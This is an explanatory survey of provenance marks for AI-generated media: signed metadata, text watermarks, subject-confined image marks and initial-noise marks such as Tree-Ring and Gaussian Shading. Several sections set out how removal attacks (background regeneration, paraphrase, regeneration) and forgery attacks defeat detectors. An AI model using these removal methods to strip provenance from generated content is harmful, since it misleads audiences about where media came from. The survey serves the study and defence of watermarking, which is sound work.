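# Can provenance marks be bound to the valuable content of generated media?

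## What is a provenance mark, and what does it mean to bind one to content?

A provenance mark is any signal, attached to or embedded in a piece of media, that shows where the media came from. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, traces the word "watermark" to thirteenth-century Italian papermakers, whose wire moulds left thinner lines in the wet sheet, visible against the light. Digital watermarking followed in the early 1990s as a defence against unauthorised copying, and interest revived after 2020 as models that generate images and text spread. Providers of these models now mark much of their output, partly because EU law has required it since August 2026. A mark is useful only while it stays on the content, so researchers have looked for ways to tie, or bind, it to whatever makes the content valuable.

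An image generator produces a picture of a dog on a beach, with an invisible watermark spread over the whole picture, and somebody wants the dog without the watermark. *Removing Watermarks with Partial Regeneration using Semantic Information* (Tallam, Cava and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to do this. One model describes the main object, the background and the style, another cuts out the object, and a third paints a new, similar background around it. The dog is unchanged and the detector no longer finds the watermark, so someone who only wanted the dog has lost very little.

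### Signed metadata and watermarks

Some provenance marks are attached to the content, while others are embedded in it. Signed metadata is the first kind, a cryptographically signed note attached to a file. The main standard for these notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 300 member organisations and individuals. Each note contains statements about the file (for instance, that a program "created" or "edited" it), a structure that connects those statements to a signer, and a digital signature over the whole (C2PA, 2025). Every note must also include what C2PA calls a hard binding, typically a hash, which is a short number computed from the file's bytes that changes if even one byte does. Anyone can then check that the note belongs to this exact file and that a trusted party signed it, but the check does not establish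 that the statements are true.

The exactness that makes the note trustworthy also makes it easy to lose. Social media platforms resize and recompress pictures, and C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt the notes when they do. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways metadata is lost. None of these requires any skill, and most happen without any intent to hide anything.

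A watermark, by contrast, is a signal in the content itself, in the pixels of a picture or the choice of words in a text. A detector reads it, usually with a secret key. It can outlast a screenshot or a copy-and-paste, but it holds far less information than a signed note, so OpenAI uses both for its images. In what C2PA calls a soft binding, the watermark holds an identifier that software uses to look up a stored copy of the note after the file has lost its own. If there is no watermark either, software can search with a fingerprint, a set of features computed from the picture without embedding anything in it. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

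Both C2PA terms describe the link between a note and a file. Binding a watermark to valuable content instead concerns what an attacker has to damage to remove the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* illustrates the difference. Converting or re-saving a file can strip its signed note and leave the picture intact. Heavily editing, paraphrasing or translating text, or mixing it into other writing, removes the text watermark, but each of these also alters the text.

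### Removal and forgery

An attacker may want to remove a mark or forge one. Removal means changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark but the content keeps its value. Forgery, which many papers call spoofing, means making the detector find a mark on content that the provider never produced. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" for a mark's ability to survive removal attempts and ordinary handling, and "security" for its resistance to forgery and misuse.

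A person who removes a mark typically wants to pass off generated content as something else, whereas a forger may want to blame a provider for content it had no part in. For example, obscene pictures with a forged mark could harm the reputation of the model's developer, according to *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023). In its experiments, blending watermarked noise into clean images made every scheme tested worse at telling marked images from unmarked ones. A forger usually doesn't need the key. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI output, an attacker with a large collection of marked and unmarked text can learn roughly which words a mark favours, and then write text that scores high (forgery) or low (removal).

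Defending against one of these attacks can make the other easier. A robust mark is designed to survive small edits, so an attacker can change a single word to make a text false, and the mark will still indicate that the provider was involved. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) treats this weakness as inherent to robust marks. By contrast, nobody can forge a digital signature on the text without the private key, but a single edit invalidates the signature, and removing it is trivial. A claim that binding makes a mark "stronger" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the attack.

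### What a detector measures

A detector is a program that takes an image or text and a key, and returns a score. The key is a secret number that determines the mark's pattern. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector reports a mark. Cao and colleagues assume that the algorithm may be public as long as the key remains secret.

The arithmetic is that of coin tosses. Suppose the key labels each possible word at each point in a text "heads" or "tails", so that a writer who does not know the key lands on heads half of the time by chance. A marking model leans towards heads. In Cao (2025), in *Watermarking for AI Content Detection*, the equivalent of heads is a secret list of "green" words, and the detector flags a text in which their share is significantly too high. Now take a text with 200 such choices. Without a mark one expects 100 heads, with a standard deviation of √(200 ×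 ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A text with 130 heads lies 30 above expectation, which gives

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2.

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the signal exceeds what chance would give. Fewer than one in 50,000 runs of 200 fair coin tosses produce 130 or more heads, so chance is a poor explanation for such a result. Many image detectors work similarly. They read a string of bits from the picture and count how many match the expected string. On average, half would match by chance.

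The threshold depends on how many false positives a provider will accept. If the detector may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the threshold in this example is 117 heads, a z-score of about 2.4. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is then the share of marked texts that reach 117. If the model lands on heads 65% of the time, roughly 98% of marked texts will do so. If editing lowers the rate of heads to 55%, the average text still has 110 heads, a faint trace of the mark, but only about 18% of texts reach the threshold. In practice, an attacker can remove the mark by pushing the score below the threshold, without erasing every trace. A 1% false-positive rate is also lenient for large-scale use, since a platform that screens a million human-made pictures would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

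Detection also depends on the length of the text. With only 50 choices and the same 65% of heads, the average z-score drops to 2.1, below the threshold. This is why Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) warns that detection works poorly on small samples.

### Where a mark can enter during generation

Where a provider can place a mark depends on how the model produces its output. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, learns during training to estimate the random noise that engineers have added to pictures. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and, guided by a text prompt, repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it until a clean picture remains. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The initial noise influences the composition, so the same prompt with different noise yields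 a different picture. A provider can mark the finished pixels or put a secret pattern into the initial noise. Many papers call the second kind of mark a "semantic watermark". The name is somewhat misleading because the pattern has no fixed relation to what the picture shows, and "initial-noise mark" is more accurate. To read such a mark, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the initial noise, a procedure called inversion, and compares the estimate with the pattern. Attackers also use such models for regeneration, in which the model rebuilds a similar image from a degraded copy.

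A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one by a random draw. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", an example from *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026), nearly all the probability falls on one answer. After "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and the reader will hardly care which one appears. Entropy measures this freedom as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If only two words are possible, the entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when one has a 99% chance.

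Anthropic's watermark changes the source of randomness a model uses to choose each word. A key and the few preceding words determine which plausible candidate the model picks, and anyone with the key can later check whether the text fits that pattern. When entropy is low, the model has little or no choice, which leaves little or no room for a mark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's title, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia", and says the mark is also weak in code and light proofreading. This makes it hard to bind a mark to the valuable content of text, because a fact, name or figure is often both the most valuable token in a sentence and the one over which the model has the least choice.

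### An older principle and its difficulty

The idea of placing a mark in the valuable part of the content predates generative AI. *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features* (Yoo, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) takes it from work on images by Cox and colleagues (1997), who argued that a mark belongs in the parts of a picture that matter most to the eye. Compression or slight blurring will remove a mark placed in fine detail, and viewers won't notice the change. If the mark is in the large shapes and strong contrasts by which people recognise a picture, an attacker has to damage the picture to remove it, making the picture hardly worth stealing.

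But changes to significant components are also the ones people see. For images, the 1990s solution was to spread the mark thinly over many strong components, so that no single change is visible but someone with the key can detect the sum. This works for the same reason as the coin example, in which no individual toss looks suspicious but 200 together do. Text offers much less room because, as Yoo and colleagues note, a changed word is far easier to notice than a changed pixel. They therefore leave the key words of a sentence alone and use them to determine which neighbouring word will carry the mark. An attacker who wants to preserve the meaning will tend to keep the key words, so the detector can find the place again. This is a compromise, because the mark is near the valuable words rather than in them, and an attacker can keep every key word and still change the neighbours.

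### Three meanings of binding

Proposals to bind marks to content have at least three different things in mind, and the distinction matters because they protect against different attacks.

The most literal form of binding is placement, where the provider puts the signal in the valuable part of the content, such as the pixels of the dog instead of those of the beach. Somebody who replaces the background then keeps the mark along with the dog.

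Binding can also mean placing the mark in the content's structure or meaning instead of its surface detail. In an image, the mark may be in the overall composition, which persists when fine texture changes. In a text, it may be in the choice among whole sentences with different meanings or, as Cao describes, in an adjustment to the internal representation from which the model generates the words. Such a mark might survive a paraphrase that replaces every word but keeps the meaning. However, the detector has to recover structure or meaning from altered content, which is harder than counting words.

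In a content-dependent mark, the provider computes the pattern from the content of the image or text, usually together with the key. The detector computes the pattern again from the content it receives and looks for it. If a forger copies the mark from a picture of a dog onto a picture of a politician, the detector will compute a different pattern and reject the mark. It is much less clear that this helps against removal, because an attacker who alters the content just enough to make the detector compute the wrong pattern may escape detection even though the original pattern is still there.

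### The price of removal

All of these schemes can be compared by how much value the content loses in the least damaging attack that brings the score below the threshold. Signed metadata does badly by this measure because a screenshot removes it and the picture looks the same. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word will remove its text watermark, while light editing probably will not. The loss is then whatever a full rewrite takes away in meaning and style, which may not be much with a capable paraphrasing model.

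The measured loss depends on which part of the picture is compared. Image researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026), a study of removal attacks, counts an attack as useful only if the visible picture stays close to the original, and classes a strong diffusion attack that redraws the scene as aggressive regeneration. By that criterion, the attack that moved the dog to a new beach fails. Tallam and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a similarity score for the whole picture suggests heavy damage even though the dog has not changed, and they introduced a masked version of SSIM that compares only the foreground. The right measure depends on how the picture is used. For a portrait or a product shot, the masked score is probably closer to what the user cares about. In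 a news photograph of a man in a flooded street, most of the value is in the flood, and the masked score could stay high even if the flood were removed.

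## Can a mark be placed in the main subject of a picture?

The case for marking the subject rests on the success of SemanticRegen, the attack that gave the dog a new beach. Tallam and colleagues tested it on four watermarks, using pictures from 1,000 prompts for each. StegaStamp, Stable Signature and an older wavelet method each hide a string of bits. Such marks are usually measured by bit accuracy, the share of bits the detector reads correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. Tallam and colleagues counted a mark as removed below 0.75, and SemanticRegen brought the three methods down to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51. Tree-Ring instead hides a pattern in the initial noise, and its detector returns a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the pattern at least as well by chance. They counted this mark as removed when the p-value was above 0.05. SemanticRegen raised the average p-value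 to 0.10, while none of the ten other attacks raised it above 0.02.

The Tree-Ring result is less decisive than it looks. The p-values of unmarked pictures should average about 0.5, so an average of 0.10 means that some trace of the mark is left. A criterion of 0.05 also implies that the detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked pictures. A provider that accepts only 1% would look for p-values below 0.01, and by that standard a strong whole-image regeneration attack, with its average of 0.02, removed the mark as well. For StegaStamp, simple distortion did slightly better than SemanticRegen (0.68). The main advantage of SemanticRegen is therefore how much of the subject it preserves, which Tallam and colleagues measure with masked similarity:

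mSSIM = SSIM(M × X, M × X′).

Here X is the picture before the attack, X′ is the picture after it, and M is a mask that equals 1 on the subject and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by M turns everything outside the subject black in both pictures. On this masked measure, SemanticRegen scored 0.94 or 0.95 for all four watermarks, whereas its ordinary SSIM over the whole picture was only 0.41 to 0.46. Distortion scored 0.83 to 0.86 on the masked measure, and the gentlest regeneration attacks scored 0.91 to 0.93, only slightly below SemanticRegen.

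Masked similarity overstates how well every attack preserves the subject, because the areas outside it are black in both pictures. SSIM is an average over small windows, and a window that is black in both pictures scores 1. If the subject fills a fifth of the frame, a score of 0.94 corresponds to roughly 0.70 inside the subject, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94. The dog looks very similar after the attack, but its pixels have changed, which matters a good deal for marks placed in the dog.

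Tallam and colleagues say that the attack works best when a picture's meaning lies in a few objects that stand out from the background. If the objects cover too much of the frame, the procedure can instead repaint them and keep the rest. All four watermarks in the test covered the whole picture, so a natural response is to put the mark where the attacker would rather not paint.

### Marks confined to the subject

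Ding, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ONRW*, do this for finished pictures. Their method inverts a picture to estimate its initial noise, then adjusts that noise in small steps until a fixed decoder can read a 48-bit message from the picture that the noise produces. Two penalties limit changes to the layout and the pixels. To find the foreground, the method uses cross-attention, the part of a diffusion model that links each patch of the picture to the words of the caption. Averaging the strength of these links over all generation steps gives a map P, which is high on the dog and low on the sand. The mask and the final picture are then

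M = P / max(P)

x_final = M × x_marked + (1 − M) × x_original.

The final picture uses the marked pixel where M is 1 and the original pixel where M is 0. Where M is 0.3, it applies 30% of the change. An optional hard mask rounds M to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

Ding and colleagues compared versions with and without the mask, measuring quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how close a picture is to the original (higher is closer). Without a mask, PSNR was 22.3 dB and the decoder read 99.96% of the bits correctly. The soft mask raised PSNR to about 27 dB, and accuracy was still 99.3%. The hard mask raised PSNR to between 26.2 and 26.7 dB, but accuracy dropped to 93–94%, or about three wrong bits in 48. The hard mask confines the mark to the subject but makes it the hardest to read. Ding and colleagues chose the soft mask, which leaves a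 weakened mark in the background.

Part of the gain in quality comes from copying back the original background, which repairs some of the damage done by inverting and rebuilding the picture. That process lowered PSNR to 26.5 dB even without a watermark. Ding and colleagues also expect the mask to make the mark more robust, because people who edit pictures tend to spare the foreground. The comparison does not support this, since the decoder read the most bits without a mask.

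The full method averaged a bit accuracy of 0.96 on everyday photographs across ordinary transformations such as rotation, resizing and compression, compared with 0.86 for Stable Signature. Deliberate attacks did more damage. One neural compression attack left 61% of the bits correct, or about 29 of 48, fewer than the 33 a detector needs to keep false positives under 1%. Rebuilding the whole picture with a diffusion model also reduced accuracy sharply, although the mark stayed 12 percentage points ahead of Stable Signature. The main experiments did not test replacing the background, the attack a foreground mark seems best suited to withstand.

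In Devulapally, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Your Text Encoder Can Be An Object-Level Watermarking Controller*, the user chooses which object to mark. The method adds one invented word to the vocabulary of the image generator. The word consists of 768 numbers, and training adjusts them until they steer the generator towards pictures from which a decoder can read a 48-bit key. If the user writes this word next to "cat" in the prompt, the mark goes into the cat. In the last steps of generation, the method blends the attention map of the invented word into that of the cat,

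M_cat ← (1 − α) × M_cat + α × M_mark,

where α sets the strength of the blend.

Devulapally and colleagues tested whether a mark survives a change of background by cutting out the marked object and placing it on a new one. Bit accuracy was 0.99 on a white background and 0.95 on a styled one. Changing the contrast as well as using the styled background lowered it to 0.90, the worst result among the further distortions they tried there. Even cropping to 40% of the object gave 0.90. A mark in the subject can therefore survive the loss of everything around it. Several marked objects in one picture interfere with each other, with accuracy at 0.94 for two separate objects, 0.90 for three, and 0.79 for two that overlap by 40% or more.

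*SSyncOA* (Zhao, Ling and colleagues, 2024) marks objects that are later cut out and pasted into another photograph. Pasting usually shifts, turns and rescales the object, so the decoder can no longer locate the signal. The method therefore puts the object into a standard pose before both embedding and reading. It removes the background, centres the object on its centre of gravity, rotates its main axis to a fixed angle and scales it to a fixed size. After objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, the decoder read 98.7% of the 30 bits correctly. A method that marks the whole picture managed 51%, which is chance level, even though it faced only rotation and rescaling. The standard pose depends on the object's outline, so trimming or reshaping the object would presumably disrupt it. Zhao and colleagues also left out objects that filled less than a quarter of the frame, and accuracy rose with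 object size.

### The price of a smaller area

Marking only the main subject works less well when the subject is small, because a small subject holds less evidence. Suppose a picture has n patches, and each contributes a small average signal s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum over all patches has a mean of ns and a standard deviation of √n, so z = s√n. If only a fraction f of the patches carries the mark and the detector adds up exactly those, the z-score becomes s√(fn), which is √f times the whole-image value. A z-score of 10 for a mark over the whole image therefore falls to 10 × √0.2 ≈ 4.5 when the mark covers only a subject that fills 20% of the picture.

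This assumes that the detector has the subject's location. A detector that sums over the whole picture collects a fifth of the signal and all of the noise, so its z-score is 10 × 0.2 = 2, below the threshold of about 2.3 for 1% false positives.

| Share of the picture marked | z-score if the detector reads only the marked region | z-score if it reads the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
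| 50% | 7.1 | 5 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Searching for the subject also makes the mark harder to detect. A detector that tries 1,000 candidate regions and should still flag only 1% of unmarked pictures needs a false-positive rate of 0.001% per region, which raises the threshold to about 4.3. A marked dog that fills 20% of the frame would then exceed that threshold only slightly more than half the time.

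The provider could strengthen the mark instead. To return to a z-score of 10, the signal in each marked patch has to be √5, or about 2.2, times as strong, which makes the squared error there five times as large. Because the marked patches cover only a fifth of the picture, the average error and the PSNR stay the same, even though all of the distortion is now in the part that people look at.

Trained neural detectors follow the square-root rule only loosely. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on 800 pictures, marking one region in each that covered 9% to 15% of the picture on average. Its evidence score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability of getting as many bits right by guessing, so a score of 3 means one chance in a thousand. On one set of photographs, the strongest method, MaskWM, averaged 3.8 across all the benchmark's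 edits for regions under 3% of the picture and 9.7 for regions of 40% to 85%. Its z-score rose from about 3.6 to 6.3, much less than the rule predicts. PixelSeal, a method for whole pictures that Yao and colleagues confined to a region, was nearly useless on small objects, and its score rose from 0.4 to 27.4 between the same region sizes.

MaskWM also changed the pictures most, with a PSNR of 49.5 dB compared with 51 to 63 dB for the other four. The MaskWM paper, *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), reports that some marked pictures show visible artefacts, particularly in smooth background areas.

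A detector can avoid collecting noise from the unmarked background by scoring each pixel separately. In Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, the detector estimates whether each pixel carries a mark and what the message is, then averages the message estimates over the pixels it classifies as marked. Sander and colleagues recovered 32-bit messages with less than one wrong bit from regions no larger than 10% of the picture. With the same method, Yao and colleagues got only 70% of bits correct on pictures that nobody had edited. Sander and colleagues tested small regions using rectangles, whereas Yao and colleagues mostly used object outlines and irregular shapes, which may explain some of the gap. Real subjects are not rectangles, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a provider should expect.

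Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2025), in *Where is the Watermark?*, map the mark without a neural network. They divide the picture into square blocks and run the coin-toss test on each. A block's average colour and a secret key determine which ranges of values count as "green" for the numbers that describe its coarse shapes. Embedding moves each number into the nearest green range, so a block with far more than half of its numbers in green ranges probably carries the mark. In marked pictures, 92% to 95% of the area tested positive, compared with 17% to 19% in unmarked ones. These false positives arise partly because the numbers in uniform areas, such as deep shadow, can fall into green ranges together.

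Bulychev and colleagues mark whole pictures, but their figures can be used to estimate how much of the mark would remain if somebody replaced the background. If the surviving subject fills 20% of the frame, 93% of the subject and 18% of the new background would test positive, which is about a third of the total area. The map would show a green area in the shape of the subject, but a detector that judges by total area could easily miss the mark. With half the picture cropped away, the method still detected between 76% and 91% of marked pictures at about 1% false positives. Neural compression reduced detection to between 2% and 4%, and slight warping of a face broke the mark in that area. Bulychev and colleagues regard this fragility as useful because the map then shows where somebody has altered the picture, but it is a weakness for a provider that wants the mark to stay on the subject.

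### New backgrounds and new subjects

Pasting a cut-out dog onto another photograph leaves most of the dog's signal in place. Repainting the background with a generative model, however, slightly changes the dog's pixels, even though the dog looks the same. This happens because such models usually encode the whole picture, fill in the new part and decode everything again. Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of edit and found a large difference between them. The table gives the evidence scores for MaskWM, with 3 as the reference level for successful detection.

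| Edit | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1 |
| Content from another picture pasted over a random region | 8.8 to 16.0, depending on overlap with the mark |
| Random region regenerated | close to 0 |
| Random region regenerated, original pixels copied back everywhere else | 14.6 to 17.5 |
| Background regenerated around the marked region | below 3 |
| Marked region itself regenerated | below 1 |

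Regenerating the background left all five methods no better than guessing. When random regions were regenerated instead, the score stayed near zero even if the region was far from the mark, and copying back the original pixels outside the region restored it. The loss therefore comes mainly from invisible changes outside the regenerated region. Marks in areas with many edges were damaged more than marks in smooth areas. This is a problem for marks in the main subject, since fur, hair and faces have many more edges than sky or sand.

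An attacker can remove the mark by repainting the background, as long as they accept a dog that only looks the same as the original. Keeping the dog exactly as it was requires copying back its original pixels, which also restores the mark. Few attackers will mind the difference, so for these five methods, placing the mark in the subject makes the attack that SemanticRegen started with almost no harder.

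Methods that embed the mark while the picture is being generated may do better, but the benchmark did not include any. Devulapally and colleagues found that their mark kept a bit accuracy of 0.85 to 0.89 under three diffusion-based attacks on the whole picture. In those tests the mark also covered the whole picture, and their object-level tests used cut-outs and ordinary distortions instead. Somebody would have to run the same diffusion-based attacks on a marked object that fills a fifth of the frame, where there is less evidence for a detector to use.

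Regenerating the subject itself removes the mark for all five methods in the benchmark, because it replaces the pixels that held the mark. The experiments by Ding, Devulapally and Zhao and their colleagues do not cover this case. The attacker ends up with a different dog, and whether that matters depends on the use. An advertiser who needs any friendly dog loses nothing, but someone who wants to pass off a generated picture of a particular politician as real needs that politician's face.

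Yao and colleagues also report that the maps of the marked region partly survived this attack. For the method by Sander and colleagues, the map's overlap with the original region was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, although the bits were recovered no better than chance. On unedited marked pictures, the overlap was only 0.29. Since the map improved once the marked pixels were gone, it was probably responding to the edit rather than the mark, which would make it weak evidence of where the picture came from.

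### Who decides what is valuable

To mark the subject of a picture, the provider must settle what the subject is before anyone attacks the picture. In ONRW the caption and the model's attention map determine the subject, and in the method with the invented word the user chooses it. An attacker with a particular use in mind may want a different part of the picture. Someone who takes a generated street scene for its shopfront will discard the marked pedestrian. Attention maps also sometimes miss their targets. Devulapally and colleagues found that the mark can spill beyond the chosen object, and that with four or more marked objects it spread over most of the picture. An external segmentation model gave sharper boundaries but made the method depend on another system.

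For faces, some researchers have instead kept the mark out of the most valuable region. Face-swapping software replaces the face and leaves the rest of the photograph, so a mark in the face disappears with it. *Towards Generalized Proactive Defense against Face Swapping with Contour-Hybrid Watermark* (2025) puts the mark in a band around the face, including the ears and hair, which the swap leaves largely unchanged and cropping is unlikely to remove. *RecoverMark* (2026) hides an encoded copy of the face in the background, so that software can recover the original after a manipulation. Both choices make sense if the attacker wants to keep the setting and replace the face, but they fail against SemanticRegen, where the attacker keeps the face and replaces the setting. A provider that doesn't know which attack to expect would have to mark both regions, which is close to marking the whole picture.

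Many pictures have no single subject. In a landscape, a crowd or a textile pattern, the value is spread over the frame, so a mask that follows the value covers nearly everything. Such a mask loses little evidence but also gives little protection, because an attacker can sacrifice any part that the intended use does not need.

Marking only part of a picture also makes it harder to judge the whole. Sander and colleagues point out that a detector that flags a picture because of one small marked area may be unfair to artists who used an AI model to fill in a corner, while one that ignores small areas lets people effectively remove a mark by pasting marked content into something larger. A photographer who adds a generated dog to a real beach can end up with the same map of marked areas as a forger who puts a real beach behind a generated dog. Even if the detector shows that the dog is marked,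 a platform still has to decide how to label the whole picture.

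## Can a mark be carried by the overall structure of a picture?

Repainting the background with a generative model removes a mark from the subject because it slightly changes pixels everywhere. A provider could instead put the mark in something that small pixel changes barely affect, such as the arrangement of the whole scene. Initial-noise marks try to do this by changing the random noise from which the generator starts. For a 512 × 512 picture from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, this noise is a block of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The software normally draws each number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but for a marked picture it fits the numbers to a secret pattern.

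The detector reads the mark by inversion, which estimates the starting noise from the model's compressed form of the picture, typically in 50 steps. This works because common generation procedures add no new randomness after the start, so each starting noise leads to one picture by a fixed path. Inversion retraces that path, assuming that the change from one step to the next is about the same in both directions. The detector rarely has the prompt, so it uses an empty one. The estimated noise is therefore only approximate, but a test that compares thousands of numbers with a pattern can tolerate many errors.

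### Rings in the noise

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, put the pattern in the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. In a circle around the coarsest waves, they replace the random values with concentric rings, each with one constant value, and then convert the result back into ordinary noise. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a rotated ring is still the same ring. The detector measures the average distance between the recovered noise and the key,

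d = (1/|M|) Σ |kᵢ − F(x′)ᵢ|,

where M is the set of positions in the circle, kᵢ is the key's value at position i, and F(x′) is the Fourier transform of the recovered noise. A small d indicates a mark. To get a p-value, Wen and colleagues use a closely related score with squared distances, divided by the variance of the recovered noise. For an unmarked picture this score follows a known distribution (a noncentral chi-squared distribution), from which the p-value can be read off.

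Wen and colleagues compared the rings with two simpler patterns, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one. After a 75° rotation, the rings had an AUC of 0.935, while a pattern of random values had an AUC of 0.486, no better than guessing. A circle of zeros did best, at 0.994, but it allows only one key and moves the noise furthest from a Gaussian. The rings' average AUC over unedited pictures and six kinds of distortion was 0.975. However, when the detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, it found only 69.4% of the marked ones.

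Tree-Ring also has trouble telling keys apart, which matters to a provider that wants to trace pictures to individual users. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (Lee and Cho, 2026) reports that its detector picked the right key out of 2,048 only 12.5% of the time. One likely reason is that the Fourier transform of real numbers has a mirror symmetry. Tree-Ring's pattern breaks this symmetry, so the conversion back to noise discards part of the pattern. A later method, HSTR, keeps the symmetry and identified 94.6% of keys, but it also places the pattern in the centre of the noise, so the symmetry may not explain the whole gain.

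### Bits in the signs

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, use the signs of the noise values to hold a 256-bit message. They copy each bit 64 times to fill all 16,384 positions and encrypt the result, which turns it into a string of bits that looks random. If m is the encrypted bit at one position, the noise value there is

z = Φ⁻¹((u + m)/2),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns probabilities into Gaussian values. When m is 0, z is negative, and when m is 1, z is positive. The size of z remains random. Because encrypted bits are 0 or 1 equally often, the noise as a whole has the usual Gaussian distribution.

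The detector inverts the picture, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. If 30% of the signs are wrong at random positions, a bit has about 19 wrong copies on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The vote can fail only if at least 32 copies are wrong, so fewer than one bit in a thousand comes out wrong. Even with 40% of signs wrong, about 95% of the bits are still correct. For a service with 100,000 users and an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector needs only about 71% of the bits to be correct.

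Yang and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones without breaking the cipher. The proof depends on the encryption looking fresh for every picture. If a single key and nonce (a number meant to be used only once) are used throughout, every picture starts from the same one of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible combinations of signs. The *Supplementary Material for Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* notes that the published code draws new values for each picture, but that the original paper did not make clear that this was necessary, and some later studies reused the same values. Fresh values protect quality but require the provider to manage many keys.

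### Hidden checks

A pseudorandom code avoids this problem by producing a different pattern each time, even with the same key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) proposed replacing a generator's random choices with codewords that look random to anyone without the key. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applied this idea to the signs of the initial noise.

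Their key is a long list of small groups of positions, with three positions per group in most experiments. In a codeword, the three signs in a group usually multiply to +1, whereas in ordinary noise they do so half of the time. The detector counts the groups that pass, giving more weight to large noise values because inversion is less likely to flip their signs. If a fraction p of the signs is wrong and there are t positions per group, the share of passing groups is at most

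½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

With groups of three signs (t = 3), 76% of groups still pass the check when a tenth of the signs are wrong, but only 53% do when 30% are wrong. The signal fades quickly because a single wrong sign spoils a group. Larger groups make the mark harder for outsiders to discover, but the signal fades even faster. With groups of two, there are fast ways to detect the mark without the key.

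Gunn and colleagues prove that, for suitable settings, no efficient program can distinguish the marked generator from the unmarked one, even after many queries. Their experiments used smaller settings than the proof requires, and they advise against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical. Still, a neural network they trained on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures did no better than guessing on new ones, though the same network learned to recognise every other mark they tested.

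### Quality and variety

These marks don't alter a finished picture, so there is no original to compare a marked picture with. Researchers compare whole collections instead, often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two collections have more similar statistics. Gunn and colleagues measured it for two sets of prompts, using one key for all pictures:

| Noise | FID, everyday photo captions | FID, prompts written for Stable Diffusion |
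|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 |
| Gaussian Shading, same key throughout | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| Pseudorandom code | 76.6 | 63.7 |

The pseudorandom code stayed within the margin of error on both sets. Yang and colleagues also found no measurable loss for Gaussian Shading (25.20 against 25.23 on a different FID test), but Gunn and colleagues conclude from the source code that this test used a new key for every picture. When Gaussian Shading used a fixed key, pictures from the same prompt became noticeably more alike. Their average LPIPS dropped from 0.757 to 0.650, while the pseudorandom code scored 0.759. LPIPS measures perceptual distance and is 0 for identical pictures. The loss of variety affects the many users who generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best.

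### Why these marks survive ordinary handling

A pixel-level mark has to be faint because it changes a picture that already exists. A mark in the initial noise doesn't have this limit. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov et al., 2024) explains that a huge number of different pictures can satisfy a prompt, and the mark only influences which of them appears. The signal can therefore occupy every noise value at full strength. Much of the noise's influence is also on larger features, which compression and blurring largely spare, so running the generation process in reverse still recovers similar noise.

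Yang and colleagues tested this with nine distortions, including strong JPEG compression, cropping, blur and added noise. At a false positive rate of one in a million, they detected 99.7% of Gaussian Shading marks on average, compared with 89.4% for Tree-Ring and 50.2% for Stable Signature, which hides its bits through the decoder that produces the pixels. They did not test rotation, which Tree-Ring's rings are designed to survive. Stronger cropping and noise reduced Gaussian Shading's accuracy considerably. Gunn and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered detection of the pseudorandom code from 100% to 94% and visibly blurred the pictures.

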